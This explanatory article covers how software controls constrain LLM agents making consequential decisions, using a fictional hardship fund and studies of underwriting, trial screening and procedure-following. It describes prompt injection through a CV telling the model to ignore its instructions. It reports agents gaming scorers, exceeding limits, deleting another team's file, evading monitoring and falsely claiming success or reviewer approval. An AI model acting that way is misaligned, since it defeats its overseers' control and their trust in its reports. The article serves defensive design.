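# Limiting what LLM agents can do in consequential decisions: fixed action graphs, validated scores and rule-based overrides

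## The three controls and the decisions they are for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece from the text it has received. An LLM agent is an LLM that chooses steps or calls software tools to carry out a task, rather than only answering a prompt. Some organisations now let LLM agents interview people, read their documents and recommend a decision on a job application, a loan, a benefit claim or a request for care. These decisions are called consequential because they materially affect a person's access to work, money, housing, care or public services, though statutes define the term differently.

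A cautious organisation confines the agent with three controls, built in ordinary software outside the model. An action graph lists every step the agent may take and every permitted move between steps, and it includes an approved set of questions that people have written and reviewed in advance. Schema validation checks that the model's scores have the right form. Deterministic overrides are written rules that replace the model's proposal whenever their conditions are met. These controls limit the damage from bad judgements by the model but do not improve its judgement.

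### Agents and fixed workflows

People use the word "agent" in many ways, and the software developer Simon Willison complained in a December 2024 note, *Building effective agents*, that most of them assume everybody else shares their definition. He praised an essay of the same name from the AI company Anthropic for avoiding this. In it, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang drew a distinction between workflows and agents that engineers now cite widely. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the order of the steps and calls the model at particular points. In an agent, the model directs its own process, picking a tool, reading the result and picking again until the task ends or it reaches a stopping condition. Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps.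 They warned that autonomy brings higher costs and errors that compound. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the distinction.

*Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that many real systems mix workflows and agents. An agent inside an action graph is one such mixture. It is still an LLM agent because it chooses which approved question to ask next or which outcome to propose, but it cannot add an option of its own.

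*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a workflow as a fixed graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a call to a model, a tool, a router that selects the next branch, or a checkpoint where a person must approve. Its edges carry data and control from one step to the next. The toolkits LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Haystack have different interfaces, but all build this kind of graph. If a main agent instead organises the work through free-form prompting, it may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

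An LLM agent may judge every piece of evidence correctly and still mishandle the case, because it has to interpret the evidence, remember the facts and keep its place in the procedure all at once. *STAGE* (2026), which translates written business procedures into executable graphs, separates these jobs on the principle that "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control".

### Older systems with fixed questions

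Computers put prepared questions to people long before LLMs existed. Slack and colleagues pioneered computer interviews of patients in 1966, according to *The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009*. Expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules modelled on specialist knowledge, followed in the 1970s. One of them, MYCIN, advised physicians on antibiotics. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains that each of MYCIN's 65 clinical parameters had a set of properties, which could include the wording of its question, the range of expected answers, and a condition for skipping the question (there is no point in asking for an organism's subtype if the physician does not know its genus). Some 200 rules drew conclusions from the answers. Many of these rules carried a degree of certainty, but a few were absolute: RULE145 excluded five named antibiotics for a patient with meningitis. CLEOS,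 an expert system that takes the history of patients with chest pain on a tablet, still uses a structured interview, in which every respondent gets questions from the same prepared set. It asks mostly yes/no and multiple-choice questions and uses earlier answers to pick a path through more than 17,000 decision nodes. Even a well-tested list of questions can collect poor answers. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026), CLEOS's developers report high agreement with physicians' own records on risk factors such as diabetes, but only low to moderate agreement on what the pain was like.

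NHS Pathways, the telephone triage system used by the health service in England, has been in use since 2005 (NHS England, *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device*) and supports over 15 million calls a year (Royal College of General Practitioners, *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*). Specially trained call handlers without a clinical background read out questions from linked algorithms. Questions about threats to life come first, and each path ends in a level of care and a time frame (NHS Pathways, *How it works*). A clinician can take over the call when the script is not enough. The public can also answer the same algorithm online. Offices use a similar approach called robotic process automation, in which software bots carry out rule-based tasks across an organisation's existing systems. It works well while the process is stable and the data structured, but reaches its limits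 when inputs vary from case to case or a step needs judgement in context (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026, *Governed Agentic Process Automation*). A bot can copy an amount from a form, but someone or something has to read a landlord's letter to judge whether it supports the story told in that form. Organisations bring in an LLM to do that reading.

### An invented hardship fund

A fictional city hardship fund, made up of typical parts, receives 1,000 applications a month from residents who cannot afford an urgent expense. An LLM agent interviews each applicant from a set of 14 approved questions and reads the letters the applicant uploads, such as an eviction notice or a doctor's note. It scores the application from 0 to 4 on urgency, on evidence (how well the documents support the account) and on fit (how closely the request matches what the fund pays for). It then proposes one of three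 routes, which from least to most cautious are automatic payment, caseworker review and same-day caseworker review. The agent cannot propose a refusal, because only a person may refuse an application.

Two rules can change the route. Under the amount rule, a request above 500 in the local currency goes at least to a caseworker. Under the emergency rule, a request from a home without food or heat goes to same-day review if a child or a medically dependent person lives there. In a typical month, 80 cases meet the emergency rule.

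### What each control stops

The action graph is meant to stop the agent from taking wrong steps. Without it, an agent interviewing an applicant might ask about religion, repeat a question, or propose a payment before opening the letters. In the fund's workflow, software presents only the approved questions and withholds the proposal step until the agent has finished the interview and read the documents. Such a condition, which the software checks before allowing a move, is called a guard. This guard does not check whether the agent understood what it read. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool that checks workflow graphs before they run, can prove properties of the graph's structure but not the truth of what the model writes at each node. The structural proof no longer applies if the software changes the graph during a run and nobody checks it again.

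Checking outputs against a schema catches those that the rest of the system cannot use. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that an output must have. The fund's schema requires three whole numbers from 0 to 4 and the name of one of the three routes. An urgency of "high", a score of 7, a missing field and a route named "refuse" all fail the check, and the case goes to the fallback, a fixed outcome that the designers chose in advance for missing or invalid output. The check cannot catch a score that is valid but wrong, such as an urgency of 1 for a family whose boiler has failed in January. Such errors are typical of LLMs. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) identifies invented content and misinterpretation as the main way LLM steps fail, whereas conventional workflow software has to handle infrastructure crashes.

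Overrides catch those valid but wrong outputs that a rule can recognise from the facts of the case. The family with the broken boiler has a two-year-old and asks for 320. The agent scores the urgency low and proposes automatic payment, but the emergency rule moves the case to same-day review, where a caseworker can also find out whether the family has anywhere warm to sleep. Both of the fund's rules are floors, meaning that they set the least cautious route allowed and the agent can still choose a more cautious one. If the routes are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in order of increasing caution, the final route is the larger of the agent's proposal and the floor. A request for 650 that does not meet the emergency rule has a floor of 1, so a proposal of 0 becomes 1 and a proposal of 2 stays at 2.

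Pacella and colleagues tested a floor of this kind on the onboarding of new employees, where company policy required human approval for sensitive accounts. One of their two models, Qwen2.5, identified elevated risk in its written assessments but, without the floor, sent none of the 43 sensitive cases for approval. A floor prevents this failure only if the rule is right and is applied to correct facts, so Pacella and colleagues exclude corrupted inputs, policy errors and prompt injection from their guarantee. A floor also does not protect people who fall outside its condition. For example, an applicant who lives alone without heating, has no medical dependence and asks for 200 meets neither of the fund's rules. If the agent scores that case too low and proposes automatic payment, the proposal passes all three controls.

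### Requests and bounds

A designer could put the same limits in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt could tell the model to ask only certain questions, reply in a set format and send every request above 500 to a caseworker. This helps a good deal, but not enough. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in over 98 per cent of the threat episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in about 13 to 15 per cent when the policy was in its prompt.

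*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining failures to the way a model works. It separates steps that must be executed exactly as specified, such as loops, branches and sequences, from steps that need judgement under uncertainty. A programming language guarantees that the first kind run as specified. An LLM draws every output from a probability distribution, including its choice of what to do next, so an instruction can make compliance more likely but not certain. The paper's example is a request to fetch eight web pages and summarise each one. A three-line loop in code does this every time, whereas a model that runs the loop itself may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early.

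Small slips accumulate over the course of an interview. Suppose the hardship fund relied on the prompt to set the order of its interview, and the agent followed the procedure 99 per cent of the time at each of the 14 questions. If the slips were independent, about 87 per cent of interviews (0.99 to the power of 14) would have none, and around 130 applicants a month would get a defective interview. A stronger model would lower that figure, but only code that runs the sequence itself removes this kind of error altogether.

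Qi and colleagues concede that, for exploratory work with no known structure, a fixed sequence gives up the flexibility that made the model attractive. For structured tasks, they report a result from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Their system, in which a program controls the sequence and calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 for judgement, succeeded on 86.8 per cent of tasks within 15 steps. The public leaderboard showed 72.1 per cent for the same model with up to 100 steps. This is encouraging about cost and reliability, but it is weak evidence about hardship claims, where the judgement within a step is often harder than the order of the steps.

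Another weakness of a prompt is that outsiders write part of it. The developer's instructions and the applicant's letter reach the model as one stretch of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary between them. This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A letter to the hardship fund could contain a similar instruction. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the LLM that constrain what the system can do. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, also warns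 against delegating critical controls to the model.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), written at IBM Research, calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of its cases is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo accepts putting a rule in the prompt to guide the model, and objects only when designers count this as enforcement although a hard mechanism was available. No such mechanism is available for a policy like "Treat applicants with courtesy", which has no exact definition, so the fund can only instruct the model and have something else, perhaps a second model, review the tone. The fund has no good reason to leave an exact rule such as "Above 500" to a prompt.

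A rule written into software limits an agent only if each proposed action has to pass the check before it is carried out. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts agents that can choose whether to consult a policy check with systems in which no action can execute without going through it. Salesforce's documentation for its agent-building product, Agentforce, describes a simple way to achieve this. The software removes an action from the list of tools that the model receives until a condition holds, so the model cannot call it before then.

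The facts a check relies on matter as much as its position. Salesforce tells designers never to let the LLM set the variable that such a check tests, because the check would then be as inconsistent as the model. The hardship fund's amount rule avoids this problem, since software can read the amount directly from the application form. The emergency rule is harder to protect because a person or system must first establish that the home has no heat and that a child lives there. If the agent does this from a conversation and a photographed letter, one misreading is enough to stop the rule from applying.

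## Choosing what the model decides and what rules or people decide

Most consequential decisions mix rules, facts and judgement. Software cannot apply even the hardship fund's short emergency rule until someone has established that a home has no heat. It therefore works better to split a decision into parts and ask whether a model, a rule or a person should handle each one than to assign the whole decision to one of them.

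### Sorting the sub-decisions

The designer first breaks the decision into questions that each have one answer. "Is this an emergency?" contains at least three questions: whether the home lacks food or heat, whether a child or medically dependent person lives there, and what the fund does if both are true. Each question belongs to one of four groups.

When policy fixes an outcome, code should apply the rule. Policy fixes the outcome if two people who have never worked at the fund would have to reach the same one, given the written rule and an agreed set of facts. Policy can also settle who decides, as it does for refusals, which the fund's software always leaves to a caseworker's judgement.

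Rules depend on facts, and the easiest facts to obtain are those a form or database already holds in a field that software can read, such as the amount requested. A lookup returns only what was recorded, so the designer still has to ask who filled in the record and when.

The model extracts facts that appear only in text, speech or images. A fact qualifies if two careful readers of the same letter would give the same answer and underline the same words. For example, when asked for the date by which a tenant must leave, the model returns the date with the sentence that supports it, or "not stated" if the letter doesn't give one.

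The remaining questions are judgements on which two experienced caseworkers with the same facts could defend different answers. The model scores each one on a written scale, and the rest of the workflow determines what follows from the score.

Extraction and judgement are easy to confuse. A fund can tell them apart by having two caseworkers answer the same question on 20 old files. If they disagree because one of them missed a line, and that person concedes on seeing it, the question calls for extraction. If they still disagree after comparing notes, it calls for judgement. If they cannot agree on what separates a 2 from a 3, the scale is not ready for a model and a person should keep answering the question.

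The order of sorting matters because a designer who starts with the model tends to ask it for everything, including the amount printed on the form. Policy comes first, since the rules determine which facts the fund needs. Lookup comes next, then extraction, and scoring is used only for what is left.

| Question in the hardship fund | Group | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the applicant request? | Look up | Software reads the form |
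| Does the residents' register list a child at the address? | Look up | Software queries the register |
| When must the tenant leave? | Extract | The model, with the supporting sentence |
| Does the home lack food or heat? | Extract | The model, from the interview and letters |
| How urgent is the need, how good is the evidence, how close is the fit? | Score | The model, from 0 to 4 on each |
| What happens to a request above 500? | Policy | The amount rule |
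| What happens in an emergency? | Policy | The emergency rule |
| Who may refuse? | Policy | A caseworker decides |

A child who spends weekdays at a grandmother's home may not be on the register there, so the fund should let either the register or the interview trigger the emergency rule. Whether someone is "medically dependent" can be a fact to extract or a judgement, depending on the doctor's note. The model can extract a statement that the patient uses powered breathing equipment. If the note only describes an illness, deciding what a cold flat would do to the patient takes judgement, and the fund may do better to ask the doctor.

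### Decisions that need no model

One objection to this approach is that a decision fully fixed by policy needs no LLM. This is correct when every fact the decision depends on can be looked up. The amount rule, for example, compares two numbers, so a model could only add errors.

It fails where the facts are buried in prose, as Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*. In one of their examples, an insurance rule allows less than 5,000 square feet of grocery space, and a market leases 12,000 square feet and uses the front half for groceries. The hard part is finding "the front half" in a paragraph about the business and knowing that it matters, after which any program can compare 6,000 with 5,000.

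An organisation can sometimes avoid the problem by adding a field to its form, which is cheaper and more reliable than extraction. It cannot do this for documents that other people write, such as a landlord's letter or a pathology report.

### A model that only extracts

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) gives the model very little to decide. TrialTriage screens patients with pancreatic cancer for a hypothetical early-stage drug trial. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a short clinical narrative and extracts seven variables: the diagnosis, the patient's age, four blood values and ECOG status (a doctor's grade from 0 to 4 of how well the patient manages everyday activities). A program called a rule engine then checks each variable against a threshold and classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous.

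If a value is missing or vague, the workflow treats the case as ambiguous and emails the investigator who runs the trial. The model extracts the value from the reply, and the rules run again. If there is no reply within 48 hours, the case goes to manual review. The investigator remains responsible for every final decision. ECOG status is a judgement, but TrialTriage accepts it only as a number that a doctor has already assigned, so the model only has to extract it.

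Kern tested the system on 90 synthetic cases, 30 each from Claude, Gemini and Grok models, with equal numbers of eligible, ineligible and ambiguous patients. It classified all 90 correctly (95 per cent confidence interval 96 to 100 per cent). In an earlier run, the output had disagreed with the answer key in more than half of the Grok cases, because the rules included "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", although the two terms mean the same disease in the trial. Kern added the synonym and ran the final evaluation on the same cases. A rule engine repeats a mistake in every case that triggers it, so one missing synonym caused more errors than careless readers would have made. The repetition also made the fault easy to notice when the output was compared with the answer key.

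Five experienced clinical reviewers classified the 30 Claude cases by hand, with an average accuracy of 96.7 per cent. Their five errors in 150 classifications were slips. For example, two reviewers accepted the same 83-year-old despite an age limit of 80, and another overlooked a liver value above the threshold. The reviewers took almost 10 minutes on average, compared with two to three for TrialTriage.

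The perfect score shows that the workflow applies its rules correctly. It is weak evidence that the workflow would do as well on real hospital records, because each case was two or three sentences long and the models wrote the cases from the same seven criteria that the rules check. Real trials of this type often have more than 60 criteria. Kern tested the email loop on only six cases, playing the investigator. Four replies supplied data that made the patients eligible, and the two that supplied no data left the cases ambiguous, as intended.

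### A model that recommends

Insurance underwriters decide whether to cover a business and on what terms, and much of that work is judgement. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts the decision and a person makes it. The workflow is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only under set conditions. The model analyses the submission, a critic challenges the draft, the model revises it once, and an underwriter receives a recommendation to bind (issue the policy), decline or refer. The critic is the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a sceptical reviewer. The agent's tools can only read data, and the output schema has no field that could bind a policy.

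Roy and Singh tested the system with and without the critic on 500 cases from an expert-validated dataset. The recommendation matched the experts' decision in 92 per cent of cases without the critic and 96 per cent with it. The number of risky businesses that the system would wrongly have insured fell from 18 to 5, and the share of cases with invented content fell from 11.3 to 3.8 per cent. The critic helped most on the 150 complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85 to 93 per cent. On the 100 simple cases, it rose only from 98 to 99 per cent. In one case, a restaurant's application indicated no alcohol service, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The model missed the contradiction when it ran without the critic. The critic caught it, as a human underwriter had done independently.

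These figures measure the value of the critic, not the state machine, because the study did not test a version without the fixed states. They also do not show whether the system is better than an underwriter, because the experts' decisions were treated as the correct answers, so the manual process scored 100 per cent by definition. A smaller test of 25 cases examined the limits of the agent's authority more directly. The agent suggested actions beyond its authority seven times without the critic and never with it. The human checkpoint prevents such suggestions from taking effect automatically, but a hurried underwriter might still follow one.

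A better division of decisions between the model and rules might have prevented one of the remaining errors. A business had a daycare on its premises, which should have triggered a special underwriting rule, but neither the model nor the critic fully recognised this. If the model had only had to list the activities on the premises, a rule could have looked for "daycare" in the list. Roy and Singh suggest this kind of division as future work, with a rule engine for eligibility and the model for judgement.

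### A model that decides

Richardson and colleagues gave the model the most power. In their experiment, it accepts or rejects small-business insurance applications itself and refers to a person only those it cannot resolve. They used an LLM to generate a 143-page guidebook of underwriting rules and 635 applications, five for each of 127 types of business, and human reviewers checked the expected answers.

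They compared three systems. The simplest calls the model once, with the application and a fixed portion of the guidebook. The next adds retrieval, in which software searches the guidebook for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The most structured system, which they call agentic, works in steps. It makes an initial check, identifies what is missing, searches the guidebook again or consults outside data, works through rules that combine several facts, and then reviews the decision. Output that the software cannot read goes to a person.

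With GPT-5.2, overall accuracy was 77.6 per cent for the single call, 76.9 per cent with retrieval and 86.5 per cent for the structured system. The much cheaper GPT-4o-mini reached 85.1 per cent in the structured system, well above GPT-5.2 in a single call. The results by type of application, all with GPT-5.2, show where the gain came from.

| Type of application (127 each) | Single call | With retrieval | Structured steps |
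|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several facts combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that outside data supply | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Lacks a fact that nobody can supply | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |

The biggest improvement is in the last row, where the case should be referred but a single call tends to guess. Part of the gain in the row above comes from access to outside data, which the single call lacked, rather than from structure.

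The second row is the most worrying for anyone who would let a model decide alone. The structured system got 23 of 127 applications wrong even though each one explicitly stated its breach of a written rule. A rule engine would catch such a breach if the model extracted the figure correctly. The structured system also mishandled 20 of the 127 cases in which the decisive fact was missing.

The three designs were used on different tasks, so comparing their accuracy figures doesn't show which is best. The hardship fund uses all three. The model only extracts the facts for the emergency rule, and it makes a recommendation when a caseworker will look at the application. For small requests outside the emergency rule, the model effectively decides, because when it proposes automatic payment, the payment is made without anyone seeing the proposal. The fund should check those payments most closely.

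### Fixed steps and free agents on the same procedures

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) directly compared looser and tighter control using *SOP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of more than 2,000 tasks based on written business procedures in fields such as healthcare and finance. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt and chose its own path. In the other, a server released the same text one step at a time, waiting for the model to report a result before releasing the next step. The experiment covered 13 procedures, four open-weight models and 15,475 trials.

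Models followed the procedure more often when the server delivered it one step at a time. The share of trials in which the model called at least half of the expected tools rose from 76 to 95 per cent for Ministral 3 8B, a small model, and from 95 to 99 per cent for Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four. When models worked freely through a procedure for vetting business customers, between 31 and 49 per cent of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks. Stepwise delivery reduced that share to between 0 and 8 per cent. Skipping the checks is a serious fault in a consequential decision even when the answer is correct, because an organisation that tells an applicant it has checked the documents must have checked them.

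Stepwise delivery lowered the accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, and Ministral's small gain could be due to chance. When answers count only if they are correct and the model followed the procedure, Ministral rose from 61.0 to 67.5 per cent, GLM 5 lost 2.9 points and the other two showed no clear change. The effect varied widely between procedures. Across the models, detection of faked web traffic gained almost 40 points, while video classification lost more than 21 because its decision tree requires the model to look ahead. Stepwise delivery also cost two to three times as much.

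The test is limited as evidence about action graphs in two ways. Calling half of the expected tools is a lenient standard, and when Schabert and Peters required all of them, GLM 5 and Kimi did slightly worse under stepwise delivery than with the full prompt. Their server also did not use the result of one step to choose the next, which they leave to future work. An action graph does choose steps this way, so it may lose less on branching procedures, but this experiment did not measure that.

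### How tight to make the limits

Designers who favour freer agents argue that nobody can foresee every case. A model needs to see the whole procedure to notice that two steps conflict and work around them. Schabert and Peters ran into this problem with a customer-service procedure that checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved. In pilot runs, giving the model one step at a time scored 14 points below giving it the full prompt. Tight control made the faulty procedure fail consistently, but the records of each step allowed a second agent to find and reorder the faulty steps within a minute, which narrowed the gap to 4 points.

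Fixed workflows also become outdated, because designers add steps to make up for weaknesses that the next model may not have. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Agentless, which follows a set sequence of locating, repairing and validating, and which fixed software bugs more effectively than agents that planned their own steps. That comparison dates from 2024 and may not hold for current models. Newer experiments give some support to the concern that workflows become outdated. Only the smallest model in Schabert and Peters's test became more accurate, and in Richardson and colleagues' study the structured system's lead over a single call narrowed from 11.7 points with GPT-4o-mini to a still substantial 8.9 with GPT-5.2.

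The main argument for tight limits is that current agents still break the limits they are given. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes fooling the scorer as well as crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20 models. The estimates are rough; the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

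Similar behaviour occurs outside tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce's own use of coding agents. Severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success each occurred in about 2 per cent of sessions. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool, so a software limit blocks only the methods it covers. Anthropic judged the real-world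 impact minimal.

Newer models do not always stay within their limits better than older ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises with its protective filters off. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out more unsanctioned attacks than two earlier OpenAI models.

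All this evidence comes from agents with broad powers over computers. An interview about a broken boiler offers far less to exploit, so the rates do not apply to the hardship fund. But even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, would affect eight applications a month.

For the fund, the case for tight limits on actions is stronger, because even an unforeseen case rarely needs an action that nobody planned for. If an applicant's flat burned down last night and none of the 14 questions fits, the agent needs to be able to send the case to a caseworker at once, and the graph can include that action at every step. The agent can have wide freedom in how it reads a letter and which approved question it asks next. Letting it invent a new kind of payment or write to the landlord would help few applicants and could harm many.

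Some limits become outdated as models improve, so the designer can note beside each one whether it helps the model or protects the applicant. Splitting a long letter into short passages helps a model that reads long texts poorly, so the fund should test that step again with each new model and drop it when it stops improving the results. The rule that only a person may refuse an application protects the applicant, so the fund should not remove it just because a new model is better.

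## Drawing the action graph and writing the approved questions

After sorting the sub-decisions into lookups, extractions, scores and rules, the designer puts them in order by drawing the action graph. The approved questions supply many of the facts these sub-decisions need.

### The parts of an action graph

An action graph consists of a finite set of steps *N*, with one starting step and at least one end state, and a set of permitted moves *M*. A move is a pair (*a*, *b*), meaning that the case may go from step *a* to step *b*. Each move has a guard *g*(*a*, *b*), a condition on the case record that is either true or false. Each step also has a time limit and a retry limit, which is the number of times the software may repeat the step after a failure. If *x* is everything the software has recorded about the case so far, the steps open at *a* are

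Next(*a*, *x*) = { *b* : (*a*, *b*) is in *M* and *g*(*a*, *b*) is true of *x* }

The agent picks from the moves whose guards are true, and the software rejects any other move. If only one move is available, the software can make it without calling the model. If none is available, the case is stuck, so the designer gives every working step one move whose guard is always true, usually one that sends the case to a person.

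The hardship fund's graph has five working steps.

| Step | Who acts | Moves out, with their guards | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the case | Software | To the interview, if the form is complete | None needed |
| Ask a question | The agent picks, the applicant answers | To another question, if one is still open; to the documents, if every question has an answer or a mark such as "unclear" | 10 minutes, 1 retry |
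| Read the documents | The agent | To scoring, if every file has extracted facts or the mark "unreadable" | 2 minutes, 2 retries |
| Score and propose | The agent | To the rules, if the output fits the schema | 1 minute, 2 retries |
| Apply the rules | Software | To automatic payment, caseworker review or same-day review | None needed |

The three routes in the last row are end states. Withdrawal is a fourth, and an applicant can withdraw at any point. From each of the first four steps, the agent or the software can hand the case over, for example because a file will not open or a time limit has passed. A handed-over case goes to the rules with "caseworker review" as its proposal, not straight into the ordinary queue, because the emergency rule might still move it to same-day review.

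The guards depend on the case record, not on the agent's reports of its own progress. The software counts the answers, so the agent cannot leave the interview just by saying it has finished.

### Why every case comes to an end

An agent that decides when to retry may never stop. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 let the model choose each next step in a loop, commonly with no formal limit on retries. Using a graph does not necessarily prevent unproductive loops, which occurred in three of the four projects built on flexible graphs but in none of the seven built as state machines. These numbers are small, and the classification was subjective.

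The paper proves that a graph must finish if it meets certain conditions. It needs a finite number of steps, all reachable from the start, and no cycles. Every step *v* needs a time limit *τ* and a retry limit *b*, and every wait for a person needs a time limit too. With no cycles, there is always some unfinished step whose predecessors have all finished, so something can always move. A step runs at most *b* + 1 times, for at most *τ* each time, and never reopens once it has closed. The total time is therefore at most

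Σ *τ*(*v*) × (*b*(*v*) + 1) + the sum of the limits on waiting for people

For the hardship fund, 14 questions at 10 minutes and two attempts each come to 280 minutes. Reading adds at most 6 minutes and scoring at most 3. Every application therefore leaves the agent within 289 minutes, a little under five hours, if the software steps take no noticeable time. (The paper also gives a limit on the number of steps, but its count omits retries and so comes out too low.)

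The interview meets the theorem's conditions, even though it looks like a cycle, because the software strikes each question off the list once it has an answer or a mark. This makes the interview a chain of at most 14 questions, and asking the same question again counts as a retry. The proof would no longer apply if the agent could reopen the interview whenever a letter raised a doubt. The fund could allow one such return and draw it as a separate step with its own limits.

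A case can end on time with the wrong result. The same paper's second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that every output is right. If errors are independent, this probability is at least the product of the values *p*(*v*), where *p*(*v*) is the probability that an output that passed the check at step *v* is right. Suppose the agent supplies five items per application, the two facts for the emergency rule and the three scores, and each accepted item is right 95 per cent of the time. All five would be right in about 77 per cent of applications (0.95 to the power of 5). About 226 applications a month would contain a mistake, and all of them would finish within the limit. The errors may also not be independent, because one badly photographed letter can spoil several items at once.

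### A graph in the prompt and a graph in software

Early experiments put the workflow in the model's prompt. *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presented procedures for 51 scenarios, from hotel reception to parcel delivery, as prose, code and flowcharts. Flowcharts worked best overall. In single-scenario tests with GPT-4o, they raised the F1 score for choosing the right tools, which combines precision and recall, from 66.3 without a workflow to 75.5. Even so, GPT-4o, the best model tested, had success rates of only 43.2 and 40.9 per cent on some tasks. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest, but developers still put procedures in prompts.

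In *FLOWAGENT*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) had the model read the workflow and used software to enforce it. In their hospital booking example, each step lists the steps that must come before it. The software tells the model in advance which steps it cannot reach yet, which they call soft control. If the model tries one anyway, the software denies the request and explains why, which is a hard constraint. When an impatient user writes "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the agent cannot report a booking it has not made.

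A newer experiment separates the effect of having a graph from the effect of checking it outside the agent. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned the written policies of a simulated airline, shop and telephone company into workflow graphs. A second model, the verifier, tracks each customer's place in the graph and sends the agent the next required step. Ordinary code stores the customer's place between turns. The table shows the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

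| Set-up | Airline (50 tasks) | Shop (40 tasks) | Telephone company (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Putting the graph in the prompt without a verifier helped a little in two settings and did considerable harm in the third. A verifier without the graph did not help much either, and the large gains came only from using both.

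The size of the gain depends on how much the order of steps matters. On all 114 shop tasks, the improvement over the agent alone was less than two percentage points and could be due to chance, while on the full set of telephone tasks the success rate rose from 19.3 to 61.4 per cent. Kang and colleagues classified every requirement in the three policies and found that 54 per cent of the telephone company's requirements depended on the outcome of an earlier action, compared with under 5 per cent at the airline and the shop. A phone technician has to diagnose the problem, give an instruction and check the result before trying the next repair. The hardship fund's interview is more like the shop tasks, because most of its questions work in any order and only a few steps need a strict order, chiefly reading the letters before making a proposal.

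*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026), by Sun, Meng and colleagues, gives similar evidence from a more artificial setting, the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The study covered more than 3,000 trials with four families of models. Its graph recorded what each player knew about the others' knowledge, rather than the steps of a workflow. On the hardest of six test positions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right action about 20 per cent of the time when it received the graph as text. When a planning program used the graph to rank three actions and the model had to pick one, the model chose correctly every time.

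Much of that success came from the planner, which had already worked out the answer. Across the six positions, the model was right in 100 per cent of trials with the ranked shortlist but only 67 per cent with a random one. A workflow guard removes forbidden moves but does not rank the rest, so guards alone are unlikely to produce a jump from 20 to 100 per cent.

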